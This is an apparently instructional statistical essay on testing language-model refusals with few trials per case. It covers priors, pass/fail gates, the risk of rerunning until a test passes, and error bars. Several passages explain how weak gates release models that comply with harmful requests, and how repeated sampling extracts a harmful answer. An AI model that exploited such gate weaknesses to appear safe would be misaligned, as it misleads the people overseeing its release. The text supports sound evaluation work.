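A Beta(0.2, 1.8) prior for a case's failure rate has an average of 10%, but most of its weight is close to zero. Nearly half of cases drawn from it fail less than 1% of the time, while about a quarter fail more than 10% of the time. The prior counts as two trials and the test adds three, so the estimate gives 3/5 of the weight to the observed failure rate and 2/5 to the prior average. Statisticians call this pull towards the average shrinkage. After 2/3 passes, the estimated failure rate is 24% rather than the observed 33%. After 3/3 passes, it is 4% rather than zero.

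| Prior on $p$ | Average | After 3/3 | After 2/3 | After 1/3 | After 0/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Beta(0.2, 1.8) | 10% | 4% | 24% | 44% | 64% |
| Beta(0.02, 1.98) | 1% | 0.4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

The estimate for a case depends on the spread of failure probabilities across cases as well as their average. The last two priors have the same average, yet a single failure leads to an estimate of 20% with one and 2% with the other. In the first, nearly all cases are almost perfectly safe and a few are bad, so a case that fails is probably one of the bad ones. In the second, every case fails about 1% of the time, so a failure is due to chance.

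With the Beta(0.2, 1.8) prior, the tester can also calculate the probability that a case's failure rate exceeds the 10% limit from the running example. That probability is 27% before testing, 13% after 3/3 and 75% after 2/3. One failure in three trials is therefore quite strong evidence against a case, even though the exact interval for its pass rate runs from 0.09 to 0.99. Most of the extra information comes from the prior's assumption about what other cases are like, which the interval doesn't use.

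One source for the prior is the test itself. Suppose the 40 cases give 32 counts of 3/3, five of 2/3, two of 1/3 and one of 0/3, for a total of 12 failures in 120 responses. A Beta(0.2, 1.8) prior predicts almost exactly these counts. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) automate this step in *Few Trials, Many Metrics* by finding the Beta distribution, or mixture of Beta distributions, that makes the observed counts most probable.

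They tested the method on maths and science questions, using five trials per question to predict results over 60 attempts. Compared with using each question's raw success rate, the fitted prior cut the average error from 13.7 percentage points to 1.4 on a set of 3,600 questions, but only from 12.9 points to 4.8 on sets of 30. The running example, with 40 cases, is much closer to the second situation, and it has only three trials per case.

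Other researchers estimate each case separately, with its own prior. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this for 100 harmful prompts sent to GPT-4o mini. This avoids assuming that the prompts are alike, but with three trials the result depends heavily on the prior the tester picks. Even a uniform prior, which may look neutral, amounts to assuming that half of all harmful requests succeed more often than not.

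A uniform prior can fit real data poorly. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) sent 5,694 prompts to Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B five times each at temperature 0.2 and, in a separate run, 150 times each. If a uniform prior were right, 96% of the prompts that passed all five trials should have failed at least once in the 150. The actual share was 16.0% for Qwen and 3.8% for Gemma.

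A Beta prior does much better when it is chosen to match the five-trial run's average failure rate and share of prompts with any failure. It predicts about 14% for Qwen and 2% for Gemma, but still underestimates hidden failures, particularly for Gemma. One reason may be that a handful of trials provides little information about very small failure probabilities. With three trials per case, we can estimate only the averages of $p$, $p^2$ and $p^3$ across cases, and many differently shaped distributions share the same three averages.

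The more serious danger is that the case differs from the others. Suppose 39 of the 40 requests are blunt demands that the model always refuses, and the last is a disguised request for a dangerous recipe. A prior fitted to the whole suite will pull the estimated compliance rate for the disguised request towards zero after a 3/3, although the other 39 are almost no evidence about it. With a Beta(0.2, 1.8) prior, the estimate after a 3/3 is 64%, even if the model complies every time. Shrinkage reduces the average error over many cases, but it can increase the error on the one that worries the tester. A prior carried over from an earlier model has the same weakness when the new model behaves differently.

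A partial remedy is to borrow information only from similar cases. Broadwater and Broadwater ranked the prompts that had passed all five trials by how closely their meaning resembled prompts that had failed. The top tenth of this ranking contained 2.4 times as many hidden failures as a random tenth would have for Qwen, and 1.7 times as many for Gemma. A model that also used features of the wording did only slightly better. So a clean count is less reassuring when a similar prompt has failed. A tester can apply that rule without fitting a prior.

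### What a single failure proves

If the judge labelled the response correctly, one failure proves, without a prior or an interval, that the failure probability is above zero. No number of passes can prove that it is zero. A count of 2/3 therefore establishes only that the failure probability is above zero; anything further is uncertain.

Observed failures usually recur. Qwen failed at least once in five trials on 771 prompts, and it failed again on 764 of them in the separate run of 150 trials. Gemma failed again on 76 of 84. These rates would probably be lower for prompts with only one failure in the first five trials, because some of the prompts counted here had several. The eight prompts on which Gemma didn't fail again may have very low failure probabilities, or the judge may have mislabelled the original responses.

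Judge errors are common enough to matter here. When one of the researchers scored 200 responses by hand, they agreed with 81% of the judge's failure labels. Repeating the trial doesn't necessarily expose such an error, since a judge that mislabels a certain kind of refusal may do so every time. Kher and colleagues also point out that when a judge's own answers vary at random, the estimated rate describes the whole testing process, including the judge, and not the model alone. Someone should read the failed response before interpreting the score statistically.

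Even when a failure is genuine, its frequency remains very uncertain. After a 2/3 result, the exact interval for the failure rate runs from 0.84% to 91%. Broadwater multiplies the failure probability by the number of requests to get the expected number of failures. For 10,000 requests like the tested one, even the lower end would mean an expected 84 harmful answers.

That lower end is only reliable for a case that the tester chose in advance. If each of the 40 cases fails one time in a thousand, there is an 11% chance of at least one failure among the 120 responses. A tester who then singled out the case that failed would wrongly conclude that it fails at least 0.8% of the time. The failure would still prove that the case can fail, even though the estimate of how often is unreliable.

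For a mild harm, such as a few lines of a copyrighted song, the sensible response to a 2/3 is to run more trials and keep the original failure in the count. Replacing the 2/3 with a new 3/3 would discard that failure, which is the most informative trial. If 27 further trials all pass, the count becomes 29/30 and the exact interval for the failure probability narrows to between 0.1% and 17%.

For a severe harm, every plausible value of $p$ may be unacceptable, in which case the developer has no reason to wait for a better estimate. Someone who wants working instructions for a weapon needs only one bad response and can keep asking. If the failure probability is 1%, a person who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

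This standard need not disqualify every model, even though Angell and colleagues found at least one harmful response to most requests when they sampled Llama 3.1 8B 10,000 times per request. A failure that appears within three trials is much more worrying than one that takes thousands. A case that fails one time in 10,000 has a 0.03% chance of failing in a three-trial test, and 40 such cases together have a 1.2% chance of producing any failure. The developer can't rule out that kind of bad luck, but would be unwise to assume it when the response contains usable instructions for a weapon.

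## How often does a three-trial gate decide wrongly?

A gate makes a false release when it passes a model that is worse than the stated limit, and a false block when it stops a model that meets the stated standard. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software that runs AI agents, argues that testers must report both error rates. Either rate alone can make a useless gate look good, because a gate that stops every model makes no false releases and one that passes every model makes no false blocks. Both rates also depend on how often the model really fails.

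### The operating characteristic curve

An operating characteristic (OC) curve plots the chance of passing a test against the true failure probability. Factories use it to plan inspections in which an inspector tests $n$ items from a batch and accepts the batch if at most $c$ are defective. Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, recommends it for planning US military equipment tests.

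For a single case, both per-case rules are plans of this kind with $n=3$. The all-pass rule allows no failures and the majority rule allows one, so their curves are:

$$P_{\text{all-pass}}=(1-p)^3\qquad P_{\text{majority}}=(1-p)^3+3p(1-p)^2$$

| Failure probability of the case | Passes the all-pass rule | Passes the majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 99.97% |
| 5% | 86% | 99% |
| 10% | 73% | 97% |
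| 20% | 51% | 90% |
| 30% | 34% | 78% |
| 50% | 13% | 50% |
| 80% | 1% | 10% |

With three trials, both curves slope gently, whereas a perfect gate's curve would stay at 100% up to the limit and then drop straight to zero. The majority rule is especially lenient, since a model that helps with a harmful request three times in ten usually passes.

Truett advises planners to choose two failure rates, one that should pass and a higher one that should fail, and to set an acceptable risk of error at each. In one example, a system that fails 10% of the time should pass and one that fails 20% of the time should not, with at most a 10% risk of error either way. That takes 86 trials, of which up to 12 may fail. Three trials are far too few to meet those limits. The all-pass rule blocks the system with the 10% failure rate 27% of the time and releases the one with the 20% rate 51% of the time. The majority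 rule blocks the first system 3% of the time and releases the second 90% of the time.

A single limit on the failure rate can't work well, however many trials the testers run, because a case just below it and a case just above it have nearly the same chance of passing. A stricter test wrongly passes fewer systems but wrongly rejects more. Truett describes a test that allows two failures in 50 trials, which makes it hard for a system that fails more than 10% of the time to pass. But a system that fails only 5% of the time, well within the requirement, passes just 54% of the time.

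The calculations below therefore treat a model as acceptable if no case fails more than 1% of the time, and unacceptable if any case fails more than 10% of the time. For models in between, either decision is tolerable.

### Forty cases at once

A suite of 40 cases gives a gate 40 chances to block the model. If every case has the same failure probability $p$, the all-pass rule releases the model with probability $(1-p)^{120}$, and the majority rule releases it with the probability of passing a single case raised to the 40th power. Truett warns that an OC curve applies only to repetitions of one task under the same conditions. A suite of different requests doesn't meet that requirement, so the table also includes models with one or two bad cases.

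| Model | All-pass | Majority | Pooled-rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case fails 0.1% of the time | 89% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| Every case fails 1% of the time | 30% | 99% | >99.9% |
| Every case fails 5% of the time | 0.2% | 75% | 61% |
| Every case fails 10% of the time | <0.1% | 32% | 4% |
| One case fails 30% of the time, the rest 1% | 11% | 77% | 99.7% |
| One case fails 30% of the time, the rest never | 34% | 78% | 100% |
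| Two cases always fail, the rest never | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The all-pass rule often blocks acceptable models. A model that fails each case 1% of the time is acceptable, but it produces an average of 1.2 failures per 120 responses and passes only 30% of the time. To have a 90% chance of release, it would have to fail less than once in about 1,100 responses. Adding cases makes the test more thorough, but it also makes it harder for a good model to pass. The same 1% model passes 55% of the time with 20 cases but only 5% of the time with 100.

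The majority rule rarely blocks the 1% model, because a block requires two failures in the same case. But in 78% of tests, it releases a model that fails one case 30% of the time. The other 39 cases don't help, because the rule judges each case only on its own three trials.

The pooled-rate rule is the best at blocking models with widespread failures, releasing only 4% of those that fail each case 10% of the time. But it doesn't block a model whose failures are confined to one or two cases. It always releases the earlier example model that fails one request every time, and would still release it if it always failed two, because 114 passes out of 120 is exactly the 95% threshold.

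How much a developer learns from the decision also depends on how common bad candidates are. Suppose one candidate in ten is bad, with one case that fails 30% of the time, and all other cases, in every candidate, fail 1% of the time. A block under the all-pass rule raises the probability that the candidate is bad only from 10% to 12%, because the rule also blocks most good candidates. A block under the majority rule raises it to 68%. A release lowers the probability from 10% to 4% under the all-pass rule, but only to 8% under the majority rule. So a developer learns little from an all-pass block or a majority release.

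These judgements assume that a 1% failure rate is tolerable. If even one harmful answer is unacceptable, the all-pass rule is right to block the model that fails 1% of the time. Every block is then correct as long as the judge labelled the failure correctly, and the only remaining errors are false releases. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes this standard for business agents. Cases that test safety rules, such as the ban on leaking personal data, must pass every repeated trial, while the target for ordinary quality rules is 95%.

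### Can a statistical correction fix the false alarms?

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing AI agents after changes, uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, a standard way to limit false alarms when a test makes many comparisons. For each case, the tester computes a p-value, here the chance of a count at least as bad as the observed one if the case meets the standard. For any case to be flagged, the smallest p-value must fall below the permitted false-alarm rate divided by the number of cases. With 40 cases and a rate of 5%, that threshold is 0.125%.

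With three trials per case, the correction mostly brings back the majority rule. For a standard of 1% failures, one failure in three trials has a p-value of 3%, which isn't small enough to block the model, but two failures have a p-value of 0.03%, which is. The gate therefore blocks exactly when some case fails at least twice. For a looser standard of 10%, two failures have a p-value of 2.8%, so the gate blocks only when a case fails all three trials. A case that fails half the time would then get through 87.5% of the time. The correction keeps false blocks rare but allows more false releases, which may be a poor trade for a safety gate.

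Bhardwaj also allows an "inconclusive" verdict. A case passes only if the whole confidence interval for its pass rate lies at or above the required rate, and fails only if the whole interval lies below it. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive, and a person decides. With a required pass rate of 90% and the Wilson intervals from the previous section, 0/3 and 1/3 fail, while 2/3 and 3/3 are inconclusive. No three-trial result can pass, so this gate requires manual review whenever the majority rule would release the model.

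That describes the evidence more accurately, but it doesn't settle whether to release a model. If every model that isn't blocked goes to a reviewer, the reviewer makes the release decision, and the reviewer's error rates are unknown unless someone measures them.

### What happened to all-pass gates in software

Software developers have long dealt with flaky tests, which pass and fail at random. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) notes that the variable results of AI agents resemble these tests. An all-pass gate counts random failures of both kinds in the same way, even though those in software tests often come from a fault in the test or the machines that run it, while a model's usually come from the model.

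Micco (2016) explains in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* that Google required all of a project's tests to pass before its release. About 1.5% of test runs gave a flaky result, and an average project had around 1,000 tests, so Micco expected about 15 of them to fail without any new fault in the code. When a test that had been passing began to fail, a flaky test was involved 84% of the time.

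Because there were so many false alarms, developers sometimes dismissed a failure as flaky and later found that their code had caused it. Even under a strict all-pass rule, a team that has learned to ignore failures may release more bad software than the OC curve suggests. Micco told a reader that Google kept no accurate count of how often flaky tests hid real bugs.

Google also let developers mark a test as flaky, and then reported a failure only if the test failed three times in a row. A safety gate shouldn't copy this rule. A model that helps with a harmful request 80% of the time has a 49% chance of refusing at least once in three trials, which would be enough to pass the case.

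Researchers who test AI agents use both standards, but to measure performance rather than to make release decisions. *Think Before You Act* (2026) runs each task three times and reports the share of tasks solved in at least one run (pass@3) and in all three (pass^3). An agent that solves every task 70% of the time would score about 97% on pass@3 and 34% on pass^3. In a safety evaluation, pass@3 mostly shows that the model can refuse, while pass^3 comes closer to showing whether it refuses reliably.

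Little published data exists on how often real release gates for language models err. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* leaves measuring missed regressions and false alarms to future work, and Song describes a method but does not report its use. The error rates in this section are therefore calculated from assumed failure probabilities.

### Rerunning until the gate passes

When a block could be a false alarm, a developer may simply rerun the test. Gradle, which makes a widely used tool for building software, says on its engineering blog that its developers used to rerun builds repeatedly in the hope of a lucky pass.

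Suppose a developer may run the whole suite up to three times and releases the model after the first run that passes. If one run passes with probability $r$, at least one of three passes with probability:

$$1-(1-r)^3$$

Reruns reduce false blocks, raising the chance of release from 30% to 66% for the model that fails each case 1% of the time. But they also raise it from 34% to 72% for the unacceptable model, which fails one case 30% of the time and never fails the others. The gate's result still doesn't distinguish the two models. With no limit on reruns, any model that can pass a single run will eventually pass, and the unacceptable model would need about three runs on average.

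Google also offered reruns of only the failed cases, which saves money. If each failed case gets up to two more sets of three trials, the acceptable model passes 99.9% of the time, but the unacceptable one still passes 72% of the time because a bad case gets up to three chances to score 3/3.

The drug industry calls this habit "testing into compliance". Some manufacturers tested a batch until one sample met the specification, then accepted the whole batch on that result. According to BioPharm International, a trade journal, this was the most significant abuse of statistics in the industry's batch testing. The US government sued one manufacturer, Barr Laboratories, which led to an influential 1993 ruling on how companies should handle failed tests. The US Food and Drug Administration's current guidance, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022),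 calls it unscientific and objectionable to repeat a test until it passes and then disregard the failures without scientific justification.

### When reruns are sound

Rerunning a test can lead to wrong decisions when the developer throws away the failed runs. Extra trials make the gate more accurate if the developer sets the number of trials and the decision rule beforehand and counts every result.

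For example, a developer could always run the suite three times, for nine trials per case, and release the model if no case fails more than once. The table compares this rule with the others.

| Rule | Most responses needed | Releases the acceptable model (every case fails 1%) | Releases the unacceptable model (one case fails 30%, the rest never) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-pass, one run | 120 | 30% | 34% |
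| All-pass, up to three full runs, accept the first clean one | 360 | 66% | 72% |
| All-pass, up to two reruns of failed cases only | under 360 in nearly all tests | 99.9% | 72% |
| Nine trials per case, all counted, one failure allowed per case | 360 | 87% | 20% |

Counting every result releases the acceptable model more often than three full reruns do, and the unacceptable one much less often, though a 20% chance of false release is still high. It also takes more responses. Counting every result always takes 360, while rerunning the whole suite stops at the first clean run and takes about 260 on average for the acceptable model.

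Similarly, FDA's guidance tells laboratories to set the maximum number of retests in advance, not to change it in response to the results, and to consider all results, passing and suspect, in the release decision. It also warns that an average can hide variation. If a drug must contain 90% to 110% of its labelled dose, results of 80%, 85% and 105% average 90%, which meets the specification even though two of the three results don't. The pooled-rate rule has the same weakness, so a developer who combines the runs should total the results for each case separately.

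FDA's guidance allows a company, after a full investigation, to release a batch despite an unexplained failure. In its example, the first test gives 89.5% and seven retests give results close to 99%. The case for release relies on all the retests measuring the same well-mixed sample, so that most of the variation comes from the measurement. Repeated trials of a language model are more like tests of whether tablets in a batch contain equal doses. FDA says an extreme result in those tests may accurately describe an uneven product. Similarly, if a model gives one harmful answer and then refuses seven times, the refusals show that the harmful answer isn't typical, but not that it was a measurement error.

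A laboratory may discard a result if it documents a fault in the test that could reasonably have caused that result. In a language model evaluation, the fault might be a server error that cut off a refusal or a judge that misclassified one. Testers who check only the failures for such faults will correct false failures but leave false passes in place, which makes the model look safer than it is. They should also check a sample of passes.

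Developers may also want to stop early when the answer is already clear, but doing so informally brings back the problem of reruns. *ConSol* (2025), a paper on saving computation by stopping early, explains that every extra look at the data is another opportunity for a false positive. Sequential tests adjust their thresholds to allow for this, but they rely on their own assumptions. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) warns that choosing items based on earlier results, or changing the model during testing, can invalidate the stopping decision. A developer who reruns only the failed cases is choosing items based on earlier results.

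### Repairing only the low scorers

After the gate blocks a release, a developer usually looks at the failed cases, changes the model or its instructions, and tests those cases again. Their scores would probably improve even if the change had done nothing, so the improvement alone doesn't show that the change worked.

A case with a true pass rate of 70% scores 1/3 or worse 22% of the time, and the developer then marks it for repair. If the repair has no effect, the case still scores 2/3 or better on the retest 78% of the time, so a useless repair usually looks like a success. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The developer selected the case partly because of bad luck in the first trials, which doesn't carry over to the retest.

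The same thing happens across a suite. In the previous section's example, 40 cases had 12 failures, all in eight cases, and a Beta(0.2, 1.8) prior described the spread of failure probabilities well. Under that prior, a developer who retested only those eight cases, with three new trials each, would see about eight failures on average, a third fewer than before, even if nothing had changed. Retesting the other 32 cases, which had perfect scores, would produce about four more, so the expected total for the suite is still 12.

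Requiring 3/3 on the retest instead of 2/3 helps a little. If the repair reduces the failure rate from 30% to 1%, the case scores 3/3 97% of the time, compared with 34% if the repair did nothing. If the developer initially gave the repair a 50% chance of working, a 3/3 raises that to 74%, while a score of 2/3 or better raises it only to 56%.

Testing the old and new versions side by side is more informative. If each version gets the same number of fresh trials and the comparison excludes the low scores that prompted the repair, the difference between the results estimates the repair's effect without distortion from bad luck in those earlier scores. Three trials of each version are still too few to detect anything but a large effect.

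The retest should also cover the cases that passed before. Some of their perfect scores were lucky, and Song argues that editing an agent's instructions to fix one case routinely breaks another, because all parts of a long prompt interact. The overall score can rise despite this damage. In Song's illustration, accuracy rises from 86% to 91% while the agent gets 4% worse at following a critical rule, such as not leaking personal data.

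A repair can also work only for the exact wording of the failed request. Song's remedy is to keep a set of cases that developers can't use while they adjust the prompt. Once someone inspects one of these cases to debug a change, that case moves to the ordinary test set and a new one replaces it. The moved case stays in the suite to check later versions, and nobody may drop it just to get a release approved.

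## Can many cases make up for few trials per case?

Many cases can make up for few trials per case if the developer wants to know the average failure rate, and this is the best argument for testing with few trials. Three trials reveal little about any one case, but 40 cases give 120 responses, and cases that happen to fail less often than their true rate tend to offset cases that happen to fail more often. Three trials per case can therefore be plenty for estimating the average, and one trial on each of a larger number of cases can be even better.

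### Two sources of error in an average

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the cases in a test as random draws from a large imaginary population of cases. The test average can then differ from the population average for two reasons. The testers may have drawn an unusually easy or hard set of cases, and the model may by chance have failed more or less often than expected on those cases. The first error depends on the between-case variance, which measures how much the failure probability $p$ varies from case to case. The second depends on the within-case variance, which measures how much results vary between trials of the same case.

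Suppose case $i$ has failure probability $p_i$, and a share $f_i$ of its $K$ trials fail. For a given $p_i$, the share $f_i$ varies around it with the binomial variance $p_i(1-p_i)/K$. By the law of total variance, the overall variance of $f_i$ is the variance of its expected value plus the average of the variance around that value:

$$\mathrm{Var}(f_i)=\mathrm{Var}(p)+\frac{E[p(1-p)]}{K}$$

The average of $n$ independently drawn cases has a variance $n$ times smaller. With $\sigma_B^2=\mathrm{Var}(p)$ for the between-case variance and $\sigma_W^2=E[p(1-p)]$ for the within-case variance, this gives:

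$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar f)=\frac{\sigma_B^2+\sigma_W^2/K}{n}$$

The standard error is the square root of this. Adding cases shrinks both terms, while adding trials per case shrinks only the second. Once $\sigma_W^2/K$ is small next to $\sigma_B^2$, further trials barely improve the precision of the average.

Miller illustrates this with questions whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The between-case variance is then 1/12 and the within-case variance 1/6, so one trial per question gives a total of 1/4. With $K$ trials, the variance falls to $(1+2/K)/3$ of that. Three trials leave 5/9 of the single-trial variance, six leave 4/9, and more trials can never bring it below 1/3. Three trials therefore achieve two thirds of the reduction that unlimited trials would.

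Miller also describes a way to remove the within-case variance without repeated sampling. If the model's first token is its whole answer, as on a multiple-choice test, the tester can read that token's probability directly. In the earlier scam email example, a tester would read off the 10% probability of "Sure" instead of sampling many answers. The method is only approximate for refusals, because the first token doesn't always determine the outcome.

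### A refusal example

An even spread between 0 and 1 describes harmful requests poorly, so this example uses the Beta(0.2, 1.8) distribution from the earlier sections, with its average failure rate of 10%. The distribution has a between-case variance of 0.03 and a within-case variance of 0.06. For 40 cases with three trials each, the variance of the average is:

$$\frac{0.03+0.06/3}{40}=0.00125$$

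The standard error is therefore 3.5 percentage points. The table shows what other designs would achieve.

| Design | Responses | Standard error of the average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 cases, 1 trial each | 40 | 4.7 points |
| 40 cases, 3 trials each | 120 | 3.5 points |
| 40 cases, 10 trials each | 400 | 3.0 points |
| 40 cases, unlimited trials | – | 2.7 points |
| 120 cases, 1 trial each | 120 | 2.7 points |
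| 12 cases, 10 trials each | 120 | 5.5 points |

A developer who has 40 cases with three trials each gains little from more trials. Seven more trials per case take 280 extra responses and reduce the error by half a point. Tripling the number of cases and running each one once reduces the error by 0.8 points with no extra responses.

The precision of the three-trial design is easy to overstate. Treating the 120 trials as independent draws with a 10% failure rate gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.1\times0.9/120}$, or 2.7 points. That would be right for 120 different cases, but not for 40 cases tried three times each. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers in this way because several answers to the same question aren't independent draws from the population.

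The effective sample size expresses the loss as a number of independent responses. It depends on the intraclass correlation $\rho$, the between-case share of the total variance of a single response:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nK}{1+(K-1)\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2+\sigma_W^2}$$

Here $\rho$ is 1/3, so the 120 trials give about as much information as 72 independent ones. If all cases had the same failure probability, $\rho$ would be 0 and all 120 trials would count as independent. If each case always passed or always failed, $\rho$ would be 1 and the second and third trials would add no information.

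Measured values suggest that repeated trials are often worth less than in this example. In Arawjo's data from six models, which answered nine public benchmarks five times each at temperature 0.7, the median intraclass correlation was about 0.75. At that value, 120 trials, three for each of 40 cases, are worth 48 independent ones. Those benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, but Broadwater's safety test, which sampled each request three times at temperature 0, had a similar result. Its published averages, pooled over four models, imply that three samples of a request were worth about 1.1 to 1.3 independent responses.

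A high correlation between trials of the same case makes a given test less precise, but it also strengthens the argument for running few trials per case. Most of the variance then lies between cases, so going beyond three trials reduces the error only slightly. With a correlation of 0.75, the standard error with three trials per case is only about 5% larger than with unlimited trials.

Three trials can even be the ideal number, because a new case costs more than a new trial. Someone has to write the request, check that it's harmful and decide what counts as a refusal, whereas another response needs only computing time and a label. If preparing a case costs $c$ times as much as running and judging one trial, the most precise average for a given budget uses:

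$$K=\sqrt{c\,\frac{\sigma_W^2}{\sigma_B^2}}$$

In the refusal example, three trials per case are best if a case costs 4.5 times as much as a trial, and ten are best if it costs 50 times as much. So a developer who wants an average across cases and writes the cases by hand can reasonably run three trials per case or somewhat more.

### Calculating the error from real counts

A tester doesn't know $\sigma_B^2$ and $\sigma_W^2$ but can estimate the standard error without them. Miller's method reduces each case to its share of failures and treats the $n$ shares as independent observations. In the suite from the earlier sections, 32 cases passed all three trials, five passed two, two passed one and one passed none. The 40 failure shares average 10%, and their variance is 0.052. Dividing the variance by 40 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, close to the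 3.5 that the Beta distribution predicts.

To plan the next test, the developer does need to separate the between-case variance from the within-case variance. With three trials per case, part of the spread among the 40 shares is luck, so their variance of 0.052 overstates the between-case variance. The within-case variance, estimated from the seven cases with both passes and failures, is 0.058. Subtracting a third of it from 0.052 leaves a between-case variance of 0.033, more than a third below the raw figure. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, tested a correction of this kind on data with five answers per question. Without it, estimates of the between-case variance in a comparison of two models were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions, because averaging over more questions doesn't remove a bias that every question shares.

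The standard error is also unreliable when failures are rare. If all 120 trials pass, every share is zero and so is the standard error, which gives the same false certainty as the normal approximation for a single 3/3. With a few failures, the standard error depends heavily on whether the suite happens to include one or two bad cases. Bowyer and colleagues' warning about the normal approximation therefore applies here too. The Wilson interval with the effective sample size is a rough remedy. For a 10% failure rate and 72 independent responses, it runs from 5% to 19%, compared with 6% to 17% if we wrongly treat all 120 as independent. Arawjo's software, evalstats, adapts the Wilson interval for repeated runs, but Arawjo leaves validation of this method to future work.

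### When the 40 cases are the whole list

So far the 40 cases have stood in for a larger population. Sometimes a developer cares about exactly those 40, for example because a regulator or an internal policy names 40 requests that the model must refuse. The choice of cases then adds no error. Wang makes the same point about a driving theory test whose questions are published in advance. Only the within-case term remains:

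$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar f)=\frac{\sigma_W^2}{nK}=\frac{0.06}{120}$$

The standard error is 2.2 points. Treating all trials as independent draws gives 2.7, so that formula now overstates the error. Ten trials per case reduce the error to 1.2 points, and more trials can bring it as close to zero as the developer likes. Running one trial on each of 120 different cases is no longer an alternative, because 80 of them aren't on the list.

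The failure rate from the same 120 responses therefore has two valid standard errors, and the developer should say which claim the rate is meant to support. A claim that the model fails on about 10% of trials of these 40 requests can use the smaller error of 2.2 points, but a claim that it fails on about 10% of harmful requests in general needs the larger error of 3.5 points.

Even the larger error estimate is valid only if the cases are drawn at random from the requests in question, and hand-picked cases rarely are. Formulas for sampling error don't include the resulting bias, and adding more cases from the same source makes the average more precise without reducing that bias.

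### Rewordings and other shared causes

Testers often enlarge a suite by rewording or translating existing cases. The formula for $n$ cases assumes that each is drawn independently, but four wordings of a request for a scam email are likely to have similar failure probabilities.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which social scientists use for data that come in related groups. It starts from the ordinary variance of the mean and adds the products of deviations for every pair of results in the same group:

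$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2=SE^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is the $i$th result in group $c$, and $\bar s$ is the overall average. If results within a group tend to lie on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. If they are unrelated, the products cancel and the error stays at its ordinary value. Repeated trials of the same case are one such group. The formula again gives about 3.6 points when applied to all 120 pass or fail results, with each case as a group.

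The correction can be large. Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on several benchmarks. On DROP, where 9,622 questions concern only 588 passages of text, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which asks the same 250 maths questions in several languages, it was 1.88 times as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

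Suppose the 40 cases in the refusal example are ten requests in four wordings each. In the worst case, all wordings of a request share the same failure probability. The standard error is then $\sqrt{0.03/10+0.06/120}$, or 5.9 points, and the 120 responses give about as much information as 26 independent ones. Angell and colleagues' results on rewording suggest that wordings are rarely this interchangeable. If half the between-case variance comes from the wording and half from the request, the standard error is 4.9 points. A tester can estimate the standard error from the data, although ten groups are too few for Miller's formula to be reliable.

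When responses share a prompt but differ in other conditions, a regression model can account for the grouping. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses such models for tests that repeat each prompt with and without web search and in different modalities. The models include a random intercept for each prompt, which is a separate baseline for how easy or hard that prompt generally is.

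Adding cases doesn't reduce the error from conditions that affect every case at once. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in benchmarks for AI agents. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. Different models do better with different scaffolds, so a ranking of models from one or two scaffolds partly reflects the choice of scaffold. With the same scaffolds, even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1.

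In a refusal test, all 40 cases may share a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and a judge. If another equally reasonable choice of prompt and judge would typically move the measured failure rate by 2 points, the standard error for 40 cases with three trials rises from 3.5 to 4.1 points, and it stays above 2 points even with a million cases. Whether the system prompt belongs in this calculation depends on what the developer is releasing. Hardy and colleagues found that tests ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold very reliably, with reliability values of 0.935 to 0.994. A developer testing the exact system it will release can treat the prompt as part of the product, but the judge's errors still count because the judge isn't part of the product.

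### Comparing two releases on the same cases

Developers often want to know whether a new release is worse than the old one. If both face the same cases, the comparison can be much more precise than either average, because a hard case is usually hard for both releases and its difficulty cancels when we subtract one result from the other. Miller calls this a free reduction in error and recommends it wherever it's practicable. The tester calculates the difference between the two releases on each case and then averages the 40 differences. Compared with two separate averages, this reduces the variance by:

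$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(p_A,p_B)}{n}$$

The covariance is large when the same cases are hard for both releases. The table gives the standard error of the difference for 40 cases, assuming that both releases' failure probabilities follow a Beta(0.2, 1.8) distribution and have a correlation of 0.9 with each other.

| Trials per case and release | Different cases for each release | Same cases for both |
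|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 points | 5.6 points |
| 3 | 5.0 points | 3.4 points |
| 10 | 4.2 points | 2.1 points |
| 30 | 4.0 points | 1.6 points |
| Unlimited | 3.9 points | 1.2 points |

Extra trials per case reduce the error more when both releases are tested on the same cases. When each release gets its own cases, going from three trials to 30 reduces the error by only a fifth, since most of it comes from the choice of cases. Sharing cases removes nearly all of that part, so the same extra trials cut the error by more than half. It also removes most of the advantage of adding new cases instead of more trials. With 120 responses from each release, 40 shared cases with three trials each give an error of 3.4 points, and 120 shared cases with one trial each give 3.2.

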